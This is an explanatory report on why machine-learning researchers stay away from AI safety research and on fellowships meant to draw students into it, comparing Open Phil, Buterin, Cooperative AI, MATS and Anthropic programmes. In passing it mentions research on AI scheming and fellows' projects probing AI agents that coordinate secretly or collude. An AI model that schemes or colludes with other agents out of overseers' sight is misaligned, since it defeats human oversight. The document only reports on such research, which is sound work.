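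Many respondents knew little about the ideas behind AI safety. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation. 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. 58% had never heard of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than people, or knew only the name.

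Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with its premises. People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who think the risks are overstated have little reason to read about them. The safety researchers in the sample, who know the concepts and worry about the risks, probably account for part of the correlation.

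Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, three about the dangers of technology and one an ordinary news article for comparison. He found no clear effect on their views. One short passage is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that explaining the arguments to researchers would make them worry more.

Students may be more worried about AI risk than their professors. Early-career researchers seemed more concerned in a 2022 AI Impacts survey of people who had published conference papers, according to a forum analysis that Gates cites but did not check. In Gates's own interviews, however, age made little difference. According to Field, about 40% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought there was more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. A student who wants to work on safety can therefore probably find sympathetic colleagues,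 though that does not guarantee funding.

### Finding a problem and the skills to solve it

The best-supported practical reason for not working on safety is the lack of a concrete problem, which general arguments about the future don't provide. Nearly all of the interested interviewees asked for more knowledge, a specific question or an incentive, and Gates concluded that people need projects related to what they already do.

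In one of the interviews, David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, describes abandoning safety problems that he and his collaborators had identified. *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), published under his name with his permission, reports that they could usually only explain the problem and demonstrate it in a toy world. After they had thought about it for a while, the result seemed too obvious to be worth a paper.

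A system that learns what people want by watching them has to allow for mistakes, or it might conclude that a distracted driver who crashed had wanted to crash. Duvenaud gave up halfway on papers about ideas like this, and almost every time, someone else wrote the same paper and made a valuable contribution. He told Gates he was a little ashamed of this and wished he had finished them.

Duvenaud's experience suggests that some researchers may not realize that certain safety problems are publishable. An experienced supervisor could tell a student that a simple result is worth writing up, but a supervisor from another subfield might find it trivial, as Duvenaud did. A shared benchmark could also help.

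Interviewees also said they lacked the right skills, though they probably lacked knowledge of safety more than technical ability. All the academics in Field's survey knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms and logistic regression, a basic statistical method, but 70% had either never heard of the safety concept of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. Safety teams at companies mainly want people who can run experiments on large models, which many machine learning students can learn to do in an ordinary project.

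Gates's standard questions and Field's statements didn't cover supervisors, so their results can't show how many people were held back by not finding one. Few professors have published much on problems such as deception and control, so a shortage of supervisors is likely in those subjects. Students do seem to be interested. Saphra told Transformer that "academia is not hurting for students", and according to the article, admission to MATS is now nearly as competitive as admission to Harvard.

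### Career cost

Very few people in these studies say they avoided safety to protect their careers. Some of the 13 interested interviewees may have meant this when they asked for incentives, and six people complained about the field's focus on benchmarks or performance. Field's nine statements do not mention careers. He based them on objections that a language model had extracted from 42 of Gates's transcripts in a search for arguments about risk.

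Duvenaud told Gates that "status or something" was probably his most important motive, though he doubted that people understand their own motives. He had chosen his research area partly because it was fun and offered problems he could solve without an enormous engineering effort. He said academics have to find a niche, most of which are not very interesting or important, and then come up with a story about why theirs will win in the end. He also thought some people stayed out of safety because it was so obscure.

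Duvenaud is unusual in that he already spent time with safety researchers and estimated that he had put 400 or 500 hours into safety research himself, so his interview can't show how common such motives are. It does describe how a career motive might go unrecognised. A student might take a topic because it leads to papers, become good at it, and later sincerely believe that it was the most important thing to study.

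If career risk were the main obstacle, established researchers should be more willing to work on alignment, because they have less to lose. In the interviews, Gates found no difference in h-index between people who were interested in this work and people who were not, and little difference in age. But with only 51 classified answers, Gates could easily have missed a moderate difference. Established researchers also have their own reasons not to switch fields, such as grants to complete, students to supervise and a reputation in another subject.

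Academics were somewhat more interested than people in industry, which fits the idea that freedom to choose a topic matters. But they still need funding, and Transformer reports that federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. This is a journalist's description, not a reason a researcher gave for staying away. The case that career drawbacks matter rests much more on how universities hire and how grants work than on researchers' own accounts.

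### Suspicion of the safety community

Some academics distrust the people who work on safety more than the subject itself. Saphra told Transformer that they felt suspicious, as you would of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has written on LessWrong that some claims popular there make established researchers think its members are at the peak of "mount stupid", where someone knows very little but is highly confident.

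According to Transformer, the forum has also hosted posts about transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", and many safety researchers live with, work with and date each other. The article is unlikely to be an outsider's attack, since Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field.

Part of the distrust is scientific. Transformer describes a paper whose authors warn that research on scheming by AI systems could repeat the failures of ape-language research from about 50 years ago. They argue that researchers already worried about dangerous AI may read too much into a model's behaviour, especially if they all belong to the same close community. A student who shared this concern might still want to study scheming, but with better controls.

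The style of safety writing can also put researchers off. In December 2022, Gates posted *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, for which machine learning researchers rated several introductions to AI safety on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. They preferred a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, and tended not to like pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who then worked for Open Philanthropy. Field says Gates found that, in general, the researchers preferred technical writing by machine learning researchers to more philosophical work. One of Field's respondents dismissed the passage they had read as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

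It is less clear whether suspicion affects what people study. None of the researchers quoted here says that dislike of the community kept them away from a safety problem, and someone can work on jailbreaks without taking part in that community. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. An advisor's suspicion probably does more harm, because a professor who associates safety with a fringe movement may discourage a student's project before hearing what it is.

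The community attracts some people too. Duvenaud called it a "surprisingly awesome group of people" and said their company was probably why he had stayed close to the field. He admired how honest they were with themselves about their motives.

But a close community can be hard to enter. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when he recruited for his team, Dovetail, it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger. A student who keeps their distance from the community may find it harder to get a job there later, even if they agree with its ideas.

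### Why stated reasons can mislead

Researchers find it easier to tell an interviewer that the argument for safety work is weak than that the work would hurt their careers, and they may come to believe the more respectable reason. Suppose 100 students start a doctorate hoping to work on safety, and 40 give up because they can't get funding for it. After several years in another subject, half of those 40 think the risk is overstated. A survey at that point would attribute 20 of the departures to disbelief and 20 to career concerns, even though lack of funding caused all 40.

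Both studies also miss many of the people whose reasons would be most informative. Gates and Field mainly contacted people who had submitted or published papers at machine learning conferences. They would not have found a student who gave up on a doctorate because no suitable advisor had a place, or one who dropped out when a safety project failed. A student who switched from safety to image generation and did well might be in the sample, but would look like any other computer vision researcher unless someone asked about earlier plans.

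Researchers who take the risk most seriously may also be missing from conference submissions. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel there was no time for writing. Such a person could be doing safety research full time without submitting anything to a conference.

Low response rates also make the figures less certain. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to complete his survey. Of the people who answered, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If only half of those who didn't answer agree, the share among everyone he contacted would be about 53%.

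Interviewees may also have wanted to please Gates, who was friendly, paid them, belonged to the safety community and had just explained why advanced AI might be dangerous. Some of the 13 people who expressed interest may have done so out of politeness, which would help explain why none of them later reported doing anything new.

A better study would ask students about their plans when they start a doctorate and every year afterward, even if they leave. Researchers could also offer students hypothetical choices, such as one between a safety project likely to produce one paper and an ordinary project likely to produce two, with the same stipend and advisor. By varying the number of papers, they could estimate how many papers students would give up to work on safety, without having to ask about their motives. Myers did something similar when he used scientists' grant applications to estimate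 the cost of changing direction.

### What has changed since 2022

Gates's interviews predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and their script used GPT-3 as its example of an impressive AI system. According to Field, the AI Impacts surveys suggest that ChatGPT significantly changed how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI. The reasons people gave in early 2022 for thinking advanced AI was impossible or centuries away are therefore mainly of historical interest, and Field's own results may also be out of date.

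Researchers also seem to know more about alignment than they did in 2022. In the 2022 interviews, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. In Field's survey, 67% of respondents, and 70% of the academics among them, knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The samples and questions differ, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but knowing a little about alignment is a stricter test than having heard of it.

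Publishable problems have probably become easier to find in interpretability and red-teaming, where Silva found many of the recent safety papers, but much less so in deception or control. Suspicion of the safety community has probably also weakened as safety has become more popular, but the evidence for this is a few people's impressions.

In 2022 Duvenaud told Gates that safety would probably become high-status at some point and that this would be "the beginning of the end". He thought that people who care mainly about status do good work for a while but let a field drift towards pointless questions. Career motives that once kept students out of safety could now bring some of them in, and those students would probably tell an interviewer that they were worried about the risk.

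## Fellowships and grants designed to free students from these pressures

Several funders have tried to make safety research easier to choose by paying students directly. Some cover most of a doctorate, and others pay for a few months of full-time research. Nearly all the evidence about these programmes comes from their sponsors, who publish the terms but seldom explain why they changed or ended a programme.

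### What a fellowship can change

A student may want to study deception in language models while the advisor's grant is for image recognition. If a fellowship pays the student's stipend and tuition, the student no longer has to produce results for the grant, and the professor can use the grant to hire someone else. If the fellowship includes a research budget, it can pay for computing time that the grant would not cover. Many funders also hold events where fellows can meet people who may notice a flaw in an idea or become coauthors. These events matter most to students whose departments have no other safety researchers.

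The length of an award affects which problems a student can realistically take on. Five years of funding from the start of a doctorate covers most of the American median of 5.6 years and all of a typical British doctorate. With one year of funding, a student could write a safety paper but would then have to return to the advisor's grant, so one-year awards favour problems that fit into a year.

A fellowship does not change how a faculty committee counts papers or what examiners accept as a thesis. The student still needs a professor to supervise the work, which may be why winners of the NSF's fellowship reported only slightly more choice of projects than similar students without one. A competitive award may help a little in a faculty search, since a professor from another field can recognise it without reading the candidate's papers.

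### The programmes compared

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran the Open Phil AI Fellowship. The Future of Life Institute's fellowships are named after Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, chose its first PhD fellows in 2025. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship.

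| Programme | Fellows | Stipend | Length | Topic | Years and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | 40 or 41 | $40,000 a year for the last two classes | Up to five years | Anything in AI | 2018–2022; no later class |
| Buterin PhD Fellowship | 15 | $40,000 a year | Five years, sometimes more | Existential safety | Classes of 2022–2025; paused |
| Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship | 4 | $80,000 a year | — | Existential safety | Classes of 2022–2024; paused |
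| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | 14 in 2026 | Up to $40,000 a year, for a few fellows | Up to three years of stipend | Cooperation involving AI | Since 2025; running |
| OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship | — | $75,000 | One year | Alignment of AGI | Offered in 2023; team since dissolved |
| Coefficient Giving career funding | No fixed number | Depends on the budget | Depends on the plan | Must lead to a career reducing catastrophic risk | Since at least 2020; open |
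| MATS | — | — | About three months | Within a mentor's stream | Running |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Several cohorts a year | $3,850 a week | Four months | Anthropic's research priorities | Next cohort in January 2027 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | One pilot cohort | Monthly | Nearly five months | OpenAI's priority areas | September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Astra Fellowship | — | $8,400 a month | Five months | Experiments, or strategy and governance | Running |

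Five members of the Open Phil class of 2022 also held Buterin fellowships. If the 2021 class had five members, the two programmes supported 51 different doctoral students in the classes of 2018 to 2025, or about six a year. Judging by Taulbee Survey figures, universities in the United States and Canada awarded about 460 AI doctorates in 2024. However much the fellowships helped their holders, most safety-minded students would still have needed an advisor's grant or a teaching job.

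### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy gave its fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) says it chose them for their academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research. Applicants did not have to propose a safety project, and UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) invited students interested in any topic within AI.

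The fellows' interests varied accordingly. In the first class, Noam Brown had built the first AI system to beat top players at no-limit poker, and Aditi Raghunathan wanted to make machine learning provably reliable against adversaries. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) lists Smitha Milli, who studied how systems could learn what people want despite their irrational behaviour, and Aidan Gomez, who sought ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters. The Future of Life Institute's stricter definition of safety would normally exclude research like Gomez's.

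A fellowship with a broad mandate suits students who do not yet know which safety problem they could make progress on. They can spend a year on robustness, decide that it matters less than they thought, and move to something else without asking the funder. But a broad mandate also allows fellows to do the research they would have done anyway.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Estimated cost | Cost per fellow |
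|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 or 5 | $1,000,000 or $1,300,000 | $250,000 or $260,000 |
| 2022 | — | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The class described in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020) drew more than twice as many applications as the 2019 class. About one applicant in 22 won a place in 2019, and about one in 80 did in 2021, assuming that class had five members. The chance of winning was too low for a student to sensibly plan a doctorate around the fellowship.

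In the 2020 call for applications, Open Philanthropy offered tuition, a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research each year until the end of the fifth year of the PhD. A student who won the fellowship in the third year would therefore have received at most three years of support. A year later, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised up to five years of support, with the possibility of renewal. Over five years, the stipend and research money would come to $250,000 before tuition. The average cost of the last two classes was therefore too low for every fellow to have received five full years of support from Open Philanthropy.

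The 2022 class looks particularly cheap because Open Philanthropy split the cost of five fellows equally with the Future of Life Institute, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022). Counting each of those five as half a fellow raises the average to about $216,000. One of the other fellows, Adam Gleave, was already in his fifth year and presumably needed much less money than a new student.

### How many fellows were there in 2021?

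Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) reports that year's class as four fellows, at a cost of about $1 million, but profiles five people. Open Philanthropy (2021) also announced four fellows in its July newsletter. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, recorded five fellows and $1.3 million.

The extra $300,000 is roughly what one more fellow would have cost. Most likely, a fifth person joined late and Open Philanthropy added a profile without updating the total. Or five people may have accepted before one withdrew, and that person's profile stayed up by mistake. Five is the better count because there are five profiles, but neither organisation has explained the difference.

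The two organisations' cost estimates can also differ when they agree on the number of fellows. Both count seven fellows in the first class, but Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) puts the cost at $1,135,000, $110,000 below Open Philanthropy's figure. Open Philanthropy warned that its totals were estimates because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain.

### Did the programme end?

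The most recent class in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* grant list is from 2022. One member, Cassidy Laidlaw, deferred until 2023, but there is no sign of a later class. The programme therefore seems to have ended, though Open Philanthropy does not appear to have announced this or given a reason.

Coefficient Giving may have decided that its general career funding, which also pays for doctorates, made a separate AI fellowship unnecessary. But that funding was already available in early 2020, so the two ran side by side for at least two years. Coefficient Giving says the career programme absorbed a biosecurity scholarship, but does not mention the AI fellowship.

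### The Buterin fellowships

The Future of Life Institute offered its PhD fellows tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 annual stipend at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. It also refunded shortlisted candidates' application fees for up to five PhD programmes. According to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, the institute matched the stipend set by the student's own programme, up to $40,000, so some fellows may have received less.

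New students had to plan to work on existential safety. Current doctoral students could apply if they would not otherwise have funding for such work, so the award was useful to someone whose advisor's grant covered another subject. The main restriction was the institute's strict definition of safety. Under it, a fellow could move from interpretability to research on deception, but could not drift into making models more accurate as easily as an Open Phil fellow could.

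The institute lists eight PhD fellows in its class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists four more people, who could receive $80,000 a year and the same research fund. A postdoc who publishes on safety with this money could become a stronger candidate for a faculty post without having to join another professor's project.

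The Future of Life Institute announced in *Fellowships* that it would take no applications in autumn 2026 for its PhD, postdoctoral or US–China governance fellowships. It wants to reassess the programme's direction and has given no date for reopening. Students who hope to start a doctorate in 2027 therefore cannot plan on the institute's Buterin fellowship. The Open Phil fellowship had already stopped accepting new fellows.

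### The pledge to give away half of one's pay

Anyone who accepts a Buterin fellowship must pledge to donate half of their gross pay each month if, within two years of completing the fellowship, they take a job at a company that is racing to build AGI and is not pushing for strong binding regulation. The donation includes half of any bonuses and stock options and goes to a charity that the fellow and the institute agree on. The pledge names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and applies even to jobs on their safety teams.

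The institute considers moving from its fellowship to such a company "a net negative for humanity" and wants safety researchers to be free from financial conflicts of interest. A student who hopes to work at OpenAI next year may hesitate to publish a paper that embarrasses OpenAI. The pledge makes that job less attractive while the student is still choosing what to study. It also discourages people from using a charity's money to train for a well-paid job at a company the charity opposes. Fellows can still take the job if they think it is worth doing for half the pay.

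Half the pay would still be a good income. OpenAI advertises a pay range for an alignment researcher that starts at $295,000. If the fellow earned that and donated half, they would keep $147,500 before tax, more than three times the fellowship stipend. Their tax would depend on whether they could deduct the donation.

Frontier labs employ many of the field's experienced researchers and control the most capable models. If their safety teams make these models less dangerous, the pledge could increase the risk by keeping well-trained people away. Supporters of the pledge tend to think that safety teams mainly help companies build dangerous systems faster or look more responsible than they are. Whether the pledge does good depends mostly on which side is right, and a funder cannot settle that by writing its own view into the terms.

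The pledge also affects who applies. A student who is sure they want a university career gives up nothing by signing. Suppose another student sees a 30% chance of joining one of the named companies soon after the fellowship and staying for two years at $295,000 a year. Half of that pay is $295,000, so the expected donation is $88,500. If an advisor would have paid the same stipend anyway, the student would accept that cost in return for a freer choice of topic, a research fund and some events. Students with debts or families to support may be less able to do so.

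A two-year limit is also long for someone with short AI timelines. If they expect AI to transform the field within four years, those two years could be half the time they have left to contribute. The limit may matter little to other fellows, who could spend two years as postdocs and then join Anthropic on full pay.

The published wording leaves open some questions that a student would need answered before signing. It sets no end date for the donations, so a fellow who joins after a year might owe half of their pay for one more year or for as long as they stay. It is also unclear what happens to someone who leaves the doctorate early and so never completes the fellowship, and who decides whether a company has started to push for binding regulation.

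### Other support for doctoral students

The Cooperative AI Foundation received 240 applications for its 2026 fellowship, 35% more than the year before, and chose 14 people. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes their projects, which include looking inside AI agents for the mechanisms that let them coordinate secretly, and planting decoy agents to find out whether others will collude. All fellows receive annual budgets for conferences and computing.

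Only the foundation's Scholars, who come from the top 1% of applicants (two or three people out of 240), also receive up to $40,000 a year for living expenses. The rest get a research budget and colleagues but still need someone else to pay their stipend, so the fellowship does not free them from relying on an advisor's grant. It works best as an addition to other funding, such as the NSF fellowship Annie Ulichney already has.

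In 2023 OpenAI offered graduate students $150,000 through its Superalignment Fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants had to describe their planned work concretely and explain why it mattered for aligning AGI. OpenAI asked fellows only to send a brief email each quarter and make their results public by the end of the grant. The funding was generous but lasted one year, so students still had to fund most of a doctorate. OpenAI has since dissolved its superalignment team, according to a New Yorker investigation described in The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

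Students who want several years of support can still apply at any time to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. It covers graduate study and postdocs, among other things, for people whose careers could help reduce global catastrophic risks. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a CV and transcripts. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks and has no fixed number of grants to award.

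The current program aims to fund students for whom the money would make a difference. Students may qualify if they cannot find enough funding, or if their existing funding requires them to teach or restricts what they study, as when a research assistantship rules out safety work. The Open Phil AI Fellowship also welcomed students who already had funding and liked its mission and community. That openness probably attracted stronger applicants and brought more prestige, but the current program should waste less money on students who are already free to choose their research.

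Coefficient Giving's published examples include Cecil Abungu, who received a grant in late 2021 for a Cambridge doctorate on law and AI. He said without the grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the degree. The funder does not report how many machine learning doctorates it supports in this way.

### Programmes that last a few months

The short programmes pay far more per month than the Buterin stipend. Four months at the Anthropic Fellows Program's rate of $3,850 a week comes to about $67,000, more than the stipend pays in a year and a half. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 a month for computing, and does not require a PhD, earlier machine learning experience or published papers. Constellation offers Astra fellows $8,400 a month and a similar computing budget for those who run experiments. *Astra Fellowship Apply by May 3rd* describes five months of in-person work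 at Constellation's Berkeley centre.

The sponsor also has more influence over the topic. Anthropic wants projects that fit its research priorities and gives each fellow a mentor from its staff. OpenAI (2026) listed robustness, safety evaluation, overseeing agents and serious misuse among the priorities for its Safety Fellowship. A student who moves from an advisor's grant to one of these programmes may be exchanging one set of priorities for another, though the new set is more likely to concern safety.

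Some programmes also go beyond safety research. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks in reinforcement learning and in machine learning systems and performance, as well as in AI safety, AI security, and economics and policy. Fellows on some of these tracks may do work that mainly makes AI more capable.

The company programmes do not offer the access that draws many researchers into industry. Anthropic's fellows mostly use public models and tools, and OpenAI's do not get access to its internal systems. For a student who already has a stipend, the main attraction is probably the mentor. At MATS, the mentor can be a funder. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a stream whose mentors include Jake Mendel, who makes grants for technical safety work.

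The timetable can be awkward for doctoral students. Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness* reports that OpenAI expects fellows to work full time. The programme runs from September to February, so most students would need a leave of absence and an advisor who could spare them. An Anthropic cohort that starts in May fits more easily into the summer, although four months is longer than most university breaks.

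### Does a short programme remove deadlines or add one?

Fellows in short programmes don't have to take courses, teach, or write progress reports for an advisor's grant. A student who has only been able to work on safety at weekends may get more done in four months than in the previous year.

But the fellowships replace those demands with a deadline. OpenAI expects fellows to produce a substantial result, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end of a programme that lasts just under 21 weeks. A fellow who spends three weeks choosing a question and three weeks writing has fewer than 15 weeks for the research. Anthropic's fellows aim for a public result, such as a paper submission, in four months. Because the goal is to submit a paper rather than get one accepted, fellows do not have to wait for reviewers, but they still have a strong reason to choose a question that will produce results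 quickly.

A student could test a new jailbreak or build a small benchmark on a short grant, but multi-year awards give students more time for problems that are slow to produce results. An Open Phil fellow could go two years without publishing a paper and keep the stipend, although their thesis committee might be less willing to accept the gap.

The conference calendar can add to the pressure. A cohort that starts in January finishes around the NeurIPS deadline in May, which makes the deadline a natural target but leaves fellows little time to recover if an experiment fails. The decision comes months after the stipend ends. If reviewers ask for more experiments, a doctoral student has to run them while working on the advisor's project again, perhaps without the computing budget that paid for the original ones.

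A short programme is most useful when the student treats it as a trial. Four months is long enough to find out whether they like safety research and whether a mentor thinks they are good at it. If both are true, they can return to the doctorate and apply for longer funding with a draft paper and a possible referee. They could also ask the mentor to co-supervise the rest of the project, which would let them continue it after the programme ends if their advisor agreed.

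## Whether the fellowships changed what students worked on

Funders usually choose fellows who already care about safety, so a fellow who publishes on safety might have done so without the award. A selection effect is a difference between fellows and other students that existed before the award. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what fellows did and what they would have done without the award.

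Nobody seems to have measured the counterfactual effect of an AI safety fellowship on research topics. The evidence consists of funders' profiles of their fellows, lists of papers, and surveys in which programmes asked their own alumni what had changed. Economists have studied fellowships in other sciences more carefully, but they mostly measured how much people published and where they found jobs.

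### Counting only the students who changed

Suppose a funder gives 20 students $250,000 each, which is what an Open Phil fellow would have received in stipend and research money over five years. Sixteen of them go on to work on safety. If 12 would have done so anyway, the fellowship changed what four of them worked on. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and the total cost is always $5 million.

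| Would have worked on safety anyway | Did work on safety | Counterfactual effect | Cost per fellow working on safety | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 8 people | $312,500 | $625,000 |
| 12 | 16 | 4 people | $312,500 | $1.25 million |
| 14 | 16 | 2 people | $312,500 | $2.5 million |
| 16 | 16 | Nobody | $312,500 | — |

In every row, the funder could truthfully announce that 80% of its fellows work on safety.

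A fellowship can also help students who would have worked on safety anyway. If it lets the 12 students spend all their research time on safety instead of half, the funder gains the equivalent of six more full-time students. With the four who changed topic, that makes ten, at $500,000 each. An advisor who no longer has to pay a fellow can also hire someone else, who may or may not work on safety.

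### What the Open Phil fellows planned to study

Open Philanthropy published a short profile of each fellow at the time of the award. The table below sorts the 41 profiles into three categories. A profile counts as safety if the student wanted to make AI safe, align it with human values, or teach it what people value or prefer. It counts as adjacent if it includes none of those aims but mentions robustness, reliability, interpretability, fairness or privacy. The rest count as other.

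| Class | Safety | Adjacent | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2020 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 15 | 14 | 12 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* describes Felix Berkenkamp as wanting robots to learn safely in the physical world, and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* describes Siddharth Karamcheti as wanting to build agents that act safely around people. Both count as safety here, but a rule limited to catastrophic risk might exclude them. The rule used here also classifies Ethan Perez as "other", although according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* he wanted to find ways to train systems to answer questions that people cannot, which is close to the safety problem of supervising systems more capable than we are.

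Of the 41 fellows, 26 did not describe a safety aim when they won the award. The fellowship could have changed the topics of many of them, especially in the first three classes. It could have changed far fewer in the last class, because eight of the 11 profiles in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* already describe a safety aim. Five of those eight fellows also held Buterin fellowships, which required a plan to work on existential safety. Three of the other six fellows in the class had a safety aim.

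The profiles are an imperfect record of what students would have done without the fellowship. Open Philanthropy looked for students interested in AI's long-term effects, so some fellows may have already intended to move into safety but not said so. Others may have described ordinary research in terms they expected the funder to like.

Open Philanthropy's announcements also don't list fellows' later papers or jobs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, and Zhijing Jin, now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, clearly continued in safety. But all three already had safety aims when they received the award, and Gleave was in his fifth year, so their later work is weak evidence that the fellowship changed what they worked on. The same would be true of any later safety papers by Collin Burns, who had not yet started his doctorate but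 already wanted to make AI more aligned with human values, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*.

The 12 people in the last column would be the most informative. If several of them moved into safety within a few years, and similar students without the fellowship did not, the fellowship probably influenced them. To find out, a researcher would have to read what each of them published before and after the award.

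### The Buterin fellows' papers

The Future of Life Institute lists 15 papers as results of its PhD fellowship. The papers are connected to five of the 15 fellows, and 11 come from Jin's research group, the Jinesis AI Lab. The other ten fellows have no papers on the list, most likely because nobody has kept it complete.

The fellowship contributed little to at least one of these papers. Jin was the first author of a paper on moral judgement in language models at NeurIPS 2022. Open Philanthropy, which paid for half of Jin's fellowship, dates its award to April of that year, and researchers normally submit to NeurIPS in May. Jin and the other authors must have done most of the research before the award.

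Several of the lab's other papers are about political bias, human rights and content moderation. Their titles alone do not show whether they meet the institute's strict definition of existential safety research.

The institute also lists only a name, a university and a class for most of its fellows, so the list doesn't show what they studied before. Five of them also have an Open Phil profile, and all five profiles count as safety under the rule above.

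The institute accepted current doctoral students only if they had no other funding for existential safety research, which should have made the fellowships more likely to change what students worked on. But it had to rely partly on what applicants told it about their alternatives, and it does not report how many fellows it chose this way.

### What former MATS fellows report

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied, and 78% of them were working on alignment or control, in a job, in an internship or independently. The share among all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of those who didn't reply were doing such work.

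MATS also asked alumni how it had affected them. Since starting the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post. MATS reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines people who were nearly certain they would not have published otherwise with people who only slightly doubted that they would have. On more specific questions, 24% said MATS had sped up their publication by at least a month, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

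Money seems to have mattered less to MATS alumni than mentors and peers did. Nearly a third would have attended without any stipend, while 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. But the alumni had only a few months of living costs to cover, and a doctoral student who needs five years of funding may value money more.

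Some of the written answers describe what students and postdocs did afterwards. One person had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Another was a postdoc who worked on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time. A doctoral student said that leaving for a while to do unrelated research had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor, and another planned to pause their PhD to join a safety team at Anthropic.

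Alumni can also influence other people's topics. One said they had interested more people at their university in alignment and that their advisor was going to teach a course on safety. Another said the safety organisation Apollo Research exists because of MATS. If so, one fellow may have created more safety jobs than the rest of the cohort took, and an average across fellows would hide most of the programme's effect.

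A second survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound. About 64% of the 106 respondents sorted by cohort reported a publication since MATS, and about a third reported a paper at a top-tier conference. The employment figures are harder to use because the written summary gives the share working at a safety organisation as "50–80%+" in each cohort, but the accompanying table shows at least 83% in every cohort.

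When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These benefits mainly help people get jobs in a field they have already chosen. The answers fit the earlier finding that safety employers rely on trusted references, and they suggest that MATS may do more to help people already interested in safety get hired than to attract new people to the field.

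### How many fellows Anthropic hired

Anthropic reports in its call for applications for 2026 that more than 40% of the first cohort of the Anthropic Fellows Program later joined the company full time, and that many others took full-time safety jobs elsewhere. The company chose these fellows, supplied their mentors and then decided whom to hire, so the programme also worked as a four-month job trial. Some of the people it hired would probably have found safety jobs through ordinary applications.

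Mentors present project ideas and fellows choose among them, so fellows work on Anthropic's safety priorities for four months, whatever they worked on before. It is harder to find out whether they continue afterwards. Anthropic does not report how many of the fellows it hired joined safety teams, or how many were doctoral students who gave up their degrees.

A student who is hired may do more safety research but have less academic freedom. Academia also loses someone who might have become a professor and supervised other students. Anthropic could learn more about the fellowship's effect by tracking the applicants it interviewed and turned down. The 40% figure would be much weaker evidence of an effect if 35% of those applicants were also in full-time safety jobs a year later than if 5% were.

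### Long-term funding in biomedicine

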